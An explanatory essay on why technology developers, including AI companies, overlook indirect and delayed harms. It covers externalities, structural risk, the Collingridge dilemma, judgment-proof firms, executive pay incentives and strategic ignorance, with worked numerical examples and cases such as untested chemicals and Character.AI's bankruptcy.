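# Why technology developers overlook indirect and long-term harms, and what could change their incentives

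## Indirect and delayed harms, and who would have to look for them

Some harms of a technology affect people who never bought it. Others appear years after release, or arise only because markets and institutions have adapted to the product. Sociologists have written about such effects since at least the 1930s, and since the late 1960s a small field called technology assessment has tried to predict them early enough for governments to respond. The developer (the company or laboratory that builds and releases a technology) is usually better placed than anyone else to look for them, because it has the designs, test results and first data on use. Yet developers tend to study the direct, immediate harms of their products and neglect the indirect or delayed ones. Incentives seem to explain a good part of this, that is, what a developer gains or loses by finding a harm, telling others about it and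 acting on it.

### Orders of risk

Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by how likely each user is to react to them, and a teenager who scrolls for hours comes away distressed. That is a first-order risk, meaning harm that a product does directly, whether through failure, misuse or working as designed. Publishers notice which stories rank highly, so they sharpen their headlines and later change what they cover, and even people who have never opened the app get worse news. This is a second-order risk, meaning harm that arises from how people, markets or institutions respond to the product. Politicians then adapt their campaigns to the new style of coverage. Any resulting damage to politics would be a third-order risk, because it comes from reactions to the publishers' response. Second- and third-order harms are commonly called indirect harms.

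The chain only defines the terms, and how far any real feed has had these effects is an empirical question. Even so, the people harmed quickly become hard for the company to identify. It could send the teenager a questionnaire through their account, but the newspaper reader may not have one. A voter who finds politics nastier than before has little reason to think of a ranking algorithm.

Writers on technology number indirect effects in different ways. Raymond Bauer's *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), an early use of the phrase in a title, came out of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society* project. Joseph Coates, who led the US National Science Foundation's programme on technology assessment in the 1970s, traced effects to the sixth order. Porter's *Technology Assessment* (1995) reproduces his chain for television, in which people first gain entertainment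 at home. They then go out less, know their neighbours less well, find it harder to unite over common problems, and depend more on their families, and finally some of them divorce. Coates was counting effects, good or bad, whereas the definitions above count only harms. Porter calls the exercise semi-serious and mentions that Coates's chains for the car and the refrigerator also end in divorce, which is a reason to be cautious about such long chains. If each of the five links after the first effect had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time.

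Indirect harms and delayed harms are different, though people often confuse them. *Technology Assessment*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), quotes Coates's 1976 definition, which emphasises consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The "or" means that a consequence needs only one of these properties. Refrigerant and spray-can gases thinned the ozone layer through chemistry alone, without anyone having to change their behaviour, so the harm was direct but slow. A faulty trading program can set off other traders and spread losses across a market within minutes, which is indirect but fast. Delay weakens incentives because the managers who made a decision can move on before its results arrive, while indirectness does so because the harm is hard to trace back to anyone.

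### Unforeseeable, unsought or ignored

An indirect or delayed harm may go unprevented because nobody could have foreseen it, because somebody could have but nobody looked, or because somebody knew and did not act. The complaint that somebody should have seen it coming does not distinguish between these failures. In 1969, a panel of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, made a related distinction between conceptual limits on assessment, which come from weak methods of analysis, and institutional limits.

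Some harms are unforeseeable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the hardest cases nearly all involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm: smog from car exhaust in the 1950s, ozone depletion in the 1970s, and hormone disruption by synthetic chemicals in the 1990s. No bonus or fine would have led a refrigerator company in 1930 to study stratospheric chemistry. Climate change, by contrast, was foreseeable. The same article points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and blames much of the later controversy on interests opposed to controls.

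Harm that nobody looked for falls between these, and it is harder to separate from unforeseeable harm than developers might like. A new technology can do harm in familiar ways. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", as the article puts it, so the maker of a new machine can still work out what it will burn, emit and leave behind as waste. What people could have foreseen also depends on how hard they looked. A workable test is whether a search using the methods of the day, at a cost that was small compared with the harm, would probably have found it. If so, better incentives might have led someone to search, and such failures to search are of most interest here.

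"The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Merton named five causes. People lack knowledge. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They act on basic values that seem to demand the act whatever follows. They make public predictions that change the behaviour they predicted. And they want the intended result so much that they do not consider the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". This last cause fits technology developers best. They can overlook harms in this way without being malicious or stupid, even when the facts they are missing would be easy to find.

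Merton also defended ignorance on the grounds that time and energy are scarce, and somebody who tried to learn every consequence before acting would never act. A company that skips a study of some remote effect has therefore not necessarily done anything wrong. That depends on whether the study would have been a poor use of resources for everyone, or only for the company.

### Costs that fall on other people

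An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the manufacturer's customers, who can buy another make if they learn of the fault, so the manufacturer bears part of the harm through lost sales. Bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who aren't customers and can hold the manufacturer to account only through a court or a regulator. Companies will therefore tend to spend less on preventing such harm than its full cost to society would justify. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, list research into a system's social impact among the costs that a company may never recover through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

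A cost can be external without being indirect, as when a brake failure injures a pedestrian. Costs that are indirect but not external are rarer. When a social media feed makes a newspaper worse, the harm falls on people as readers of the newspaper, not as customers of the feed. They are also less likely than the pedestrian to know what caused the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an innovation's benefits as typically "anticipated, concrete, immediate, and privately allocable", and its harms as the opposite in all four respects.

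### Structural risks, and a hard case

A product that works perfectly and is used by well-meaning people can still make the world more dangerous. The concept of externalities describes who bears the harm, but doesn't explain how this happens. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called this structural risk in the case of AI. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step of the causal chain, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. Taking a structural perspective means examining how a technology changes the situation in which everyone else has to make decisions.

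Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing that ability, and in a crisis even a defensively minded one would feel pressure to strike first. The resulting war would not have to involve any AI system. They leave open how plausible this is.

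They also look at how the situation can influence the technology. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death was a first-order harm caused partly by structural incentives, so structural risk is not the same as second- and third-order risk.

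Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any one party behaved differently. A harm can therefore be missed even when every party looks for it. For example, if a hundred factories each release one unit a year of a substance that is harmless below 60 units and poisonous above, each factory can study its own emissions and correctly conclude that closing would change nothing, since 99 units are as poisonous as 100.

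Whether the harm really has such a threshold matters a good deal. If damage instead rises in proportion to emissions and totals $1 billion a year, each of the 100 factories causes $10 million of it. An honest study could find that damage, and closing the factory would prevent it, unless customers took their orders to one of the other 99. If there is a threshold, the search has to cover the whole industry, and no single firm has the job of doing that. The National Academies' *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to the 1969 panel's report, warned that assessing one technology at a time would miss cumulative effects, and suggested studying all the trace elements that a person is exposed to in a lifetime.

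Calling a harm "structural" may seem to excuse the individual firm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" invites blame, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But a factory owner who can see how many other chimneys there are has information worth giving a regulator, even if closing one factory would achieve nothing.

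### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether finding a harm helps depends on when it is found. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, began *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) with two conditions for avoiding a harm. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, someone must know that the technology has or will have the harmful effect, and it must be possible to change the technology to avoid it. Collingridge argued that the two conditions rarely hold at the same time.

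A new technology is easy to change because few people own it and little else depends on it. But its effects on society are hard to predict at that stage, because they come largely from how people later use it and rearrange their lives around it. In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could have reshaped the motor car with little trouble but had no good way to predict what it would do to city air. As a technology spreads, other technologies come to rely on it, so that changing one means changing many, and firms, workers and customers acquire a stake in keeping it as it is. When the harm becomes visible, they resist change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's book on this point: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

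Regulation has plainly not been hopeless, as the dilemma would imply if taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to civil aviation, where the risks are hard to calculate but a fairly small number of competent organisations have built caution into their equipment and routines. It also cites ordinary pollution, where the mechanisms were familiar and regulators eventually succeeded, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The article finds the dilemma strongest where risks depend on behavioural, social or political responses to a technology. These second- and third-order risks become known late because the responses have to happen first, and they are difficult to control because the harm lies in what people do with the product.

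Croy raises a more basic objection to Collingridge, who thought early prediction hopeless and advised developers to choose paths they could cheaply reverse. Reversibility costs money, and developers can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of the likely harm. Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990, for example, could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. This seems right, and it gives developers facing the dilemma a reason to look for harms early. Some knowledge comes from effort and not just from the passage of time, so they can learn part of the answer while the technology is still cheap to change.

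It is not obvious who else would look for these harms. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that formal technology assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance, and have often turned to easier questions or got bogged down in procedure. Companies also carry out assessments, but Porter observes that they do so to spot threats and opportunities for their own products, and usually consider a narrower range of effects.

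### Looking, reporting and acting

Collingridge's two conditions correspond to two jobs. Someone has to look for the harm, and someone has to act on it by changing, delaying or withdrawing the product. A third job, reporting, comes between them because the researcher who finds a harm can seldom stop it. When the harm is indirect, the person who can stop it may work for a regulator or a different company.

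The incentives differ for looking for harms, reporting them and acting on them. Looking costs money and can leave a company with knowledge it would rather not have, which is the root of strategic ignorance. Reporting makes whoever does it vulnerable, as the history of Meta's research on its own users shows. Acting means giving up sales, perhaps to a rival that doesn't act. Encouraging one of these jobs can also discourage another. A law that punishes companies only for harms they knew about gives them a strong reason to act on what they find, but it also gives their lawyers an equally strong reason to advise against looking.

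## Gains kept and losses shared: the developer's payoffs

A company deciding whether to look for a harm has reason to compare the cost of looking with what the harm would cost the company. That second figure is often far smaller than the harm itself. A rough estimate of it multiplies four things:

expected private cost = p × t × min(H, A) × d

Here p is the probability that the harm happens, and t is the share traced to the developer, treated as the chance that victims can prove the developer responsible. H is the size of the harm and A is the value of the developer's assets. The developer pays at most min(H, A), the smaller of the two, because a company can't pay out more than it has. The last factor, d, reduces future costs. For a harm n years away and an annual discount rate of r, it equals 1/(1 + r)^n.

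### A $5 million study

Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm in 12 years' time, and victims would have a 30 per cent chance of proving the developer responsible. The developer has assets of $500 million and discounts future costs at 12 per cent a year. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $15 million, which discounting reduces to about $3.9 million today. If the harm occurs, society bears the full $2 billion, whoever is held responsible. Discounted at 2 per cent a year, a 10 per cent chance of that loss costs society about $158 million today, or 41 times the developer's expected cost.

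Even if a $5 million study would reveal the problem while the fix is still free, the firm would have no financial reason to commission it, because the problem's expected cost to the firm is only $3.9 million. For society, the study would be worth its price even with only a 4 per cent chance of success. At the firm's discount rate of 12 per cent, the cost to society would be about $51 million, and a 10 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify the study.

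The numbers are invented, and changing them one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Firm's expected cost | Is the study worth it for the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.9 million | No |
| Victims are certain to prove responsibility | $12.8 million | Yes |
| The firm has assets of $2 billion | $15.4 million | Yes |
| The firm discounts at 2 per cent | $11.8 million | Yes |
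| The harm is $20 billion | $3.9 million | No |
| The harm arrives after 30 years | $0.5 million | No |

The shortage of assets makes the firm's cost four times too small, slightly more than the effect of weak tracing (3.3 times) or the difference in discount rates (3.1 times). If the harm were $20 billion, the shortage of assets would account for a factor of 40, but a firm with assets greater than the harm would have no shortage. The effect of delay compounds, so for harms more than about 15 years away, discount rates become the largest factor in this example. Tracing and delay are therefore likely to be the main problems for the indirect harms of a very rich company, while a shortage of assets is more likely to be the main problem for a start-up that could cause a disaster.

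The formula leaves out gains, and a developer doesn't keep all of those either. Customers often value a product at more than they pay for it, and rivals copy good ideas. These benefits to others might be a reason not to tax or delay a useful product. But they don't justify skipping a study of its harms, because a free fix would remove the harm and keep the benefits. Most fixes reduce sales or take time, which gives the firm even less reason to look for harms.

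### Harm that is hard to trace

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes evidence on AI's risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". It found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm from scams, blackmail and fake intimate images was, even though this harm is well documented and the victims know that something has happened to them. The report also discusses "systemic" risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. These effects are likely to be harder to trace to a particular developer. Someone who loses a job after several employers adopt AI has no obvious way to tell which developer's model caused the loss.

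Bengio and colleagues were writing for governments, which can act on a statistical pattern. A claimant in court usually has to show that a particular product caused a particular loss, so a developer may pay nothing for a harm that is clear enough to concern a government.

The firm's expected cost also depends on whether victims' claims fail together or separately. The example assumes that they all depend on one disputed scientific question, so they succeed or fail together. Suppose instead that thousands of victims had separate evidence, and that those who could prove their cases accounted for 30 per cent of the harm. The firm would then owe $600 million, more than everything it owns, and its expected cost today would be $12.8 million instead of $3.9 million. The study would then be worth its price. Indirect harms seem closer to the original example. Whether a social media feed has made newspapers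 worse is much the same question for every reader, so if the evidence is too weak for one reader, it is probably too weak for all.

Legal scholars have sometimes confused this problem with a shortage of assets. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody finds, from the defendant who can't pay. Both may take less care because they expect to avoid paying part of the damages, but having more assets doesn't make a defendant easier to find.

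Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the pressure from liability when a product injures its own users, but provide too little discipline against catastrophic accidents that injure others. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill. But the distinction between harm to users and harm to others matches the one Askell and colleagues drew between drivers and pedestrians, and it doesn't depend on any view about insurance.

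### Firms that could not pay

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Shavell's corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets, considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on making it safe.

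In the model, an injurer chooses an amount of care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. If an accident would cause a loss of L, the best choice for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. But an injurer whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so if it cares only about average outcomes, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes less care than is best for society, and if y is small enough it takes none.

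Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, a rule that makes injurers pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Setting aside tracing and delay, suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 10 to 5 per cent, reducing expected harm by $100 million. Under strict liability, a firm with $500 million in assets would gain only $25 million, 5 per cent of its assets, and would refuse the precaution. Under negligence, the firm would take it, because doing so would remove all its liability, a benefit worth $50 million. A firm with assets below $400 million would refuse under either rule. The advantage of negligence also depends on a court recognising what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the missing precaution is a search for remote effects.

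As an exception to the usual result, judgment-proof injurers can be too careful, partly because money they spend on safety is money that victims could otherwise have claimed. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can't happen when precaution reduces only the size of an accident and not its likelihood. Early detection of a spreading indirect harm often works this way, so the exception often doesn't apply to it.

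Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbot characters, illustrates how little money a well-known developer may have to cover damages. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In late 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued it, and other families later sued too. The company settled those cases in 2026 for undisclosed sums, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named two winning bidders. One offered over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The sales still need a court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. Together, the two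 bids would have covered about a tenth of a $500 million judgment against the company, before any other creditor took a share.

The case doesn't show that liability destroyed the company. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). There is also no evidence that thin assets made Character.AI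 careless. The families also alleged direct harm to users, which is far easier to trace than harm to people who never opened the app.

### Managers' pay and time horizons

At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, a cost 12 years away counts for about a quarter of its size. The managers who decide may discount it even more heavily, because they can expect to have left their jobs by then, while the cost of the study appears in this year's accounts.

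Survey evidence suggests that managers sacrifice long-term value. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 firms and found that 78 per cent would give up economic value for smoother earnings. In a January 2005 draft, they also reported that most managers would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the current quarter. Executives defended such choices as the lesser evil because they expected investors to punish even a small miss severely.

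Only 10.4 per cent of those approached responded, and the executives reported what they believed they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. The sacrifices they had in mind were small or moderate. The survey did not cover safety, but managers under this kind of pressure can easily postpone a study of distant harms, because it costs money now and any benefit comes much later, mostly to other people.

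Stock options add a different distortion. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options on a million shares at $50, today's price, and is considering a launch that is equally likely to move the price to $70 or $20. Shareholders would lose $5 a share on average. The chief executive would make $20 million if the launch went well and lose nothing if it went badly, an average gain of $10 million.

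Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, looked for this effect in product safety. They followed 386 chief executives of public companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, from 2004 to 2011. They compared the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years with the company's product recalls in the following year. They counted recalls of products that could cause death, serious harm, or temporary or reversible harm (Morgenson, 2015, *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*). Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The link was weaker for executives with long tenures, and founders were "more or less immune" to it, Adam Wowak said in the university's announcement of the study (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the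 wind*).

Because pay was measured before the recalls, the recalls can't have led boards to grant more options. But riskier businesses may have both granted more options and had more recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a company that looks hard for faults may recall more products. *Swinging for the Fences* (2013) is better designed to show cause, because it uses the multi-year cycles on which companies grant options to find differences in pay that don't simply reflect a company's appetite for risk. A 10 per cent increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2 to 6 per cent, largely because the company borrowed more. This is a financial risk, not a safety risk, but borrowing can also worsen the judgment-proof problem because secured lenders collect before accident victims in a bankruptcy.

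The recall finding can't be applied directly to today's AI companies, because founders run several of the best-known ones and options seemed to matter least for founders. Adam Wowak also estimated that options had fallen from about half of chief executives' total pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15 to 20 per cent by 2015. Many boards had switched to restricted stock, which loses value when the share price falls. Wowak suggested making executives keep their shares for several years after exercising an option. That would help with harms that appear within those years, but not with a harm that takes 12 years to appear.

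### When developers would suffer too

This section has so far assumed that the developer can lose only money. Some people in debates about AI object that this leaves out the largest risk. If an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too, so they would bear the loss without a court imposing it. On this view, developers who press ahead do so because they think the danger is small or the benefits enormous. They disagree with their critics about facts and values, so better evidence is needed more than penalties.

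For extinction, this argument seems largely right that developers would look for the danger, but less convincing about whether they would act on what they found. A founder who believed that a product had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would hardly need a subsidy to spend $5 million on investigating the risk. But suppose that an ordinary person would accept a 1 per cent risk of death in return for the medicine and wealth that AI might bring. A founder who fears death just as much would get those benefits and also a fortune and a place in history. If the founder values these extras at four times the shared benefits, and the acceptable risk rises in proportion, the founder would accept 5 per cent. A rival who would go ahead anyway weakens the founder's restraint further.

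The objection is weak when the harm is diffuse and falls on outsiders. If 300 million people shared a $2 billion harm equally, each would lose about $7. If a developer's 1,000 employees were all among the victims, together they would lose less than $7,000. The developer may even benefit from some harms. If AI pushes down wages, workers lose income, while employers, who are the developer's customers, save money.

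## When knowing about a harm costs more than not knowing

The firm in the earlier example turned down a $5 million study because it could expect to save only $3.9 million. It would have accepted the study as a gift, but firms have reason to refuse some information even when it is free.

Knowing about a harm can leave a company worse off than not knowing, because other people may react to what it knows. Once it learns of a harm, it may have a legal duty to warn customers or tell a regulator. Its report may help victims sue, and a leak may bring bad publicity, as Meta found with its research on its own users. The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learns a fact first. For someone acting alone, it is never below zero, because they can ignore a useless fact and do what they would have done anyway.

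Suppose the same firm, with its $500 million in assets, is offered the study for free. The fix now costs $100 million, and bad news would raise the victims' chance of proving responsibility from 30 to 90 per cent. If the firm stays ignorant, its expected cost is $3.9 million, as before. If it accepts the study, there is a 10 per cent chance of bad news, in which case it would pay for the $100 million fix rather than face expected damages worth $116 million today. Accepting the free study therefore has an expected cost of $10 million, about $6 million more than staying ignorant.

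The same study would be worth about $148 million to society, discounting at 2 per cent, because it offers a 10 per cent chance to prevent a very large harm with a $100 million fix. The firm loses from the study only because the report could be used as evidence against it. If the firm could be sure of keeping the report secret, its expected damages after bad news would still be only $39 million, so it would decline the fix and be no worse off for knowing.

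### Telling strategic ignorance from other kinds

Strategic ignorance means avoiding information because having it would be a disadvantage. From the outside, it can look like honest ignorance, where no reasonable search would have found the harm, or inattention, where nobody thought to search. But a strategically ignorant company would refuse the information if someone offered it, while an honestly ignorant or inattentive one would accept it. Strategic ignorance also differs from concealment, where the company already knows about the harm and hides what it knows.

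The law professor Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, similarly distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. For example, researchers would need about six million rodents, half of them controls, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. No firm is to blame for skipping that experiment, but one or two short laboratory tests can give a first indication of whether a chemical is likely to be a serious hazard.

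Wagner also cites a study of nine companies in which product design was split among so many departments that senior officials could wrongly assume somebody else had checked safety. This kind of inattention can happen without anyone choosing ignorance, although a manager who notices the gap in safety checks and leaves it open is making a choice.

A company can know too little about a product's harms and still hide what it knows. A.H. Robins made the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, and its scientists complained in memos about the lack of long-term safety data. According to *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004), a court also heard evidence that the company had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results and burned hundreds of documents.

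### When firms must publish what they find

Requiring companies to disclose the risks they know about may reduce concealment, but it can also discourage them from testing their products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this trade-off.

As a simplified example, suppose buyers will pay $70 for a product of unknown risk, $90 if a test shows it is safe and $50 if a test shows it is risky. The two results are equally likely. If the firm tests and must publish the results, it will earn $90 half the time and $50 the other half. That averages $70, the same as it would earn without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

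A firm that may stay silent can publish good test results and hide bad ones. If a silent firm can charge more than $50, testing brings in more than $70 on average. The price a silent firm can charge depends on what buyers infer from silence. Suppose half of all firms can test for $5 and the other half would have to pay $40. The firms with cheap tests run them, and half of these firms get bad results and stay silent. Two-thirds of the silent firms have therefore never tested, and one-third are hiding a risky product. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value of silent firms' products, about $63.

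A firm that tests now earns about $77 on average before paying for the test, compared with $63 for a firm that doesn't. The test therefore adds about $13 (calculated from unrounded figures), so it is worth buying at $5 but not at $40. Hiding a bad result works here only because many silent firms really haven't tested. If buyers knew that every firm had tested, they would assume a silent firm had a bad result and pay it only $50.

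In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, buyers differ in how much they want the product, and firms adjust their prices to what they learn. Testing therefore has some value even when firms must publish the results, but always less than when they may stay silent. In one numerical example, the cheapest test costs 0.2. It is worth 0.175 to a firm that must publish and 0.218 to a firm that may stay silent, so firms test only if they can hide the results. Voluntary disclosure is slightly better for society in this case, because some buyers learn that a product is safer than they had feared. In another example, low risk is more likely, and firms with cheap tests run them under either rule. Mandatory disclosure is then better, because buyers also learn about unfavorable results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

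These results assume that firms pay nothing for the harm they cause. The model gives three different settings for liability:

| Liability rule | Who bears the remaining harm? | Does the disclosure rule affect testing? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Buyers | Yes, firms test less if they must publish |
| Negligence | Buyers, because firms take reasonable care and so owe nothing | Yes, in the same way |
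| Strict liability | Firms | No, because buyers expect full compensation and ignore the results |

Under strict liability, a firm still wants to know how risky its product is, because it will pay for the harm and can set its price accordingly. But it may test less or more than is best for society.

Several of the model's assumptions matter for indirect harm. One is that each firm sells a different product. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain that if rivals all sold the same product, one firm's test would benefit all of them, and each would prefer to let another pay. Another is that the state has some chance of discovering what a firm knows, but a firm can't prove to buyers that it never tested. The most important is that the people harmed are the buyers. If a social media feed makes newspapers worse, the people harmed are newspaper readers, who don't set the price of advertising in the feed.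 News of the harm, good or bad, may then not affect the company's sales, and without liability the company would have no commercial reason to test under either disclosure rule.

In the model, a firm never does worse by learning its product's risk, leaving aside the cost of the test. Under strict liability, this is because victims collect compensation whether or not the firm has tested. Wagner criticised an earlier model of Shavell's for assuming that victims can get the evidence they need without the manufacturer's research. If that research is the only likely source of proof, strict liability can give the manufacturer a reason to avoid testing.

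### Why chemical makers did not test

In the American cases that Wagner studied, people who blamed a chemical for their illness had to produce scientific evidence that the chemical could cause it. Without research on the chemical, they would usually lose, and the manufacturer was often the only party likely to do that research. Wagner calls this protection for manufacturers "immunity for ignorance".

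A company that tested thoroughly could not count on similar protection. Some states let a manufacturer defend itself by showing it had kept up with the best science of the time, but others did not, and plaintiffs could often choose where to sue. New Jersey's highest court allowed this defence in a drug case in 1984 but refused it in an asbestos case in 1986. If a court decided that a company's testing had fallen slightly short, the company lost the defence and plaintiffs could use its own results against it.

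Test results could also hurt a company more than they helped it. Wagner pointed out in 2004 that a good result might show only that rats did not get cancer from eating a substance, not that it was safe in other ways or through other kinds of exposure. Such a result would make a poor advertisement. A bad result could do lasting damage even if scientists were unsure that it applied to humans. Regulators might respond by demanding more tests or restricting sales, while a company that had not tested its product would probably escape their attention.

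Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 National Research Council study, which found no toxicity information for about 80 per cent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. Only about 10 per cent had enough information for at least a partial health assessment, compared with 94 per cent of pesticides and 92 per cent of drugs, which companies generally had to test before sale. Companies could evidently test when the law required it, but pesticides and drugs are also more obvious candidates for testing, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

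The study also found that companies had tested chemicals produced in large quantities no more often than the others. If companies had tested where the public had most to gain, they should have tested large-volume chemicals first. A later comparison focused on the chemicals produced in the largest quantities. In the late 1990s, the industry's own trade association found that about a third of its sample lacked basic screening data. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the share at about half, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, put it at 71 per cent. All these figures are decades old, so they are evidence of how companies behaved under the rules of the time, not of how much they test today.

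Some of this ignorance was reasonable. By the mid-1990s a cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million. At the lower price, studying the roughly 38,000 chemicals with no toxicity information would have cost about $76 billion, and many of them probably posed little danger. These are good reasons not to run every test on every chemical, but weak reasons to skip basic screening.

It is also hard to tell how much of the ignorance was strategic. A company may leave a chemical untested because it fears the results or merely because it sees no profit in testing, and Wagner's statistics fit either explanation. A subsidy might persuade a company that sees no profit in testing, but it could fail completely with one that fears the results.

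Court cases offer better evidence of motive. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons. A court found that by the time of trial the company still had not studied whether tampon use was related to vaginal infection. After that many complaints, inattention is a less convincing explanation. But such cases reach court because something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common strategic ignorance is.

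### Avoiding information in the laboratory

People sometimes avoid unwelcome facts even when nobody can sue them. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this with a game. Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and option B, which paid them and the stranger $5 each. When participants knew these payoffs, 74 per cent gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

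Other participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were reversed, which would make A better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 per cent chose it.

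The basic finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to see this information than when they received it automatically.

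Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Ignorance lets them take the money with a clearer conscience. But some participants might just not bother to click to reveal the information. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these explanations by giving the decision-maker's payoff to another participant. This removed the selfish reason to stay ignorant, yet 55 per cent of decision-makers in the first of four studies still avoided the information, compared with 67 per cent when their own money was at stake. Across all four studies, with 4,626 participants in total, concern for self-image explained at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention and confusion may account for much of the rest.

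Exley and Kessler also tried a version in which participants had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose an option. Their own payoff was now the same either way, so they had no selfish reason to avoid the information. Avoidance fell from 47 to 25 per cent.

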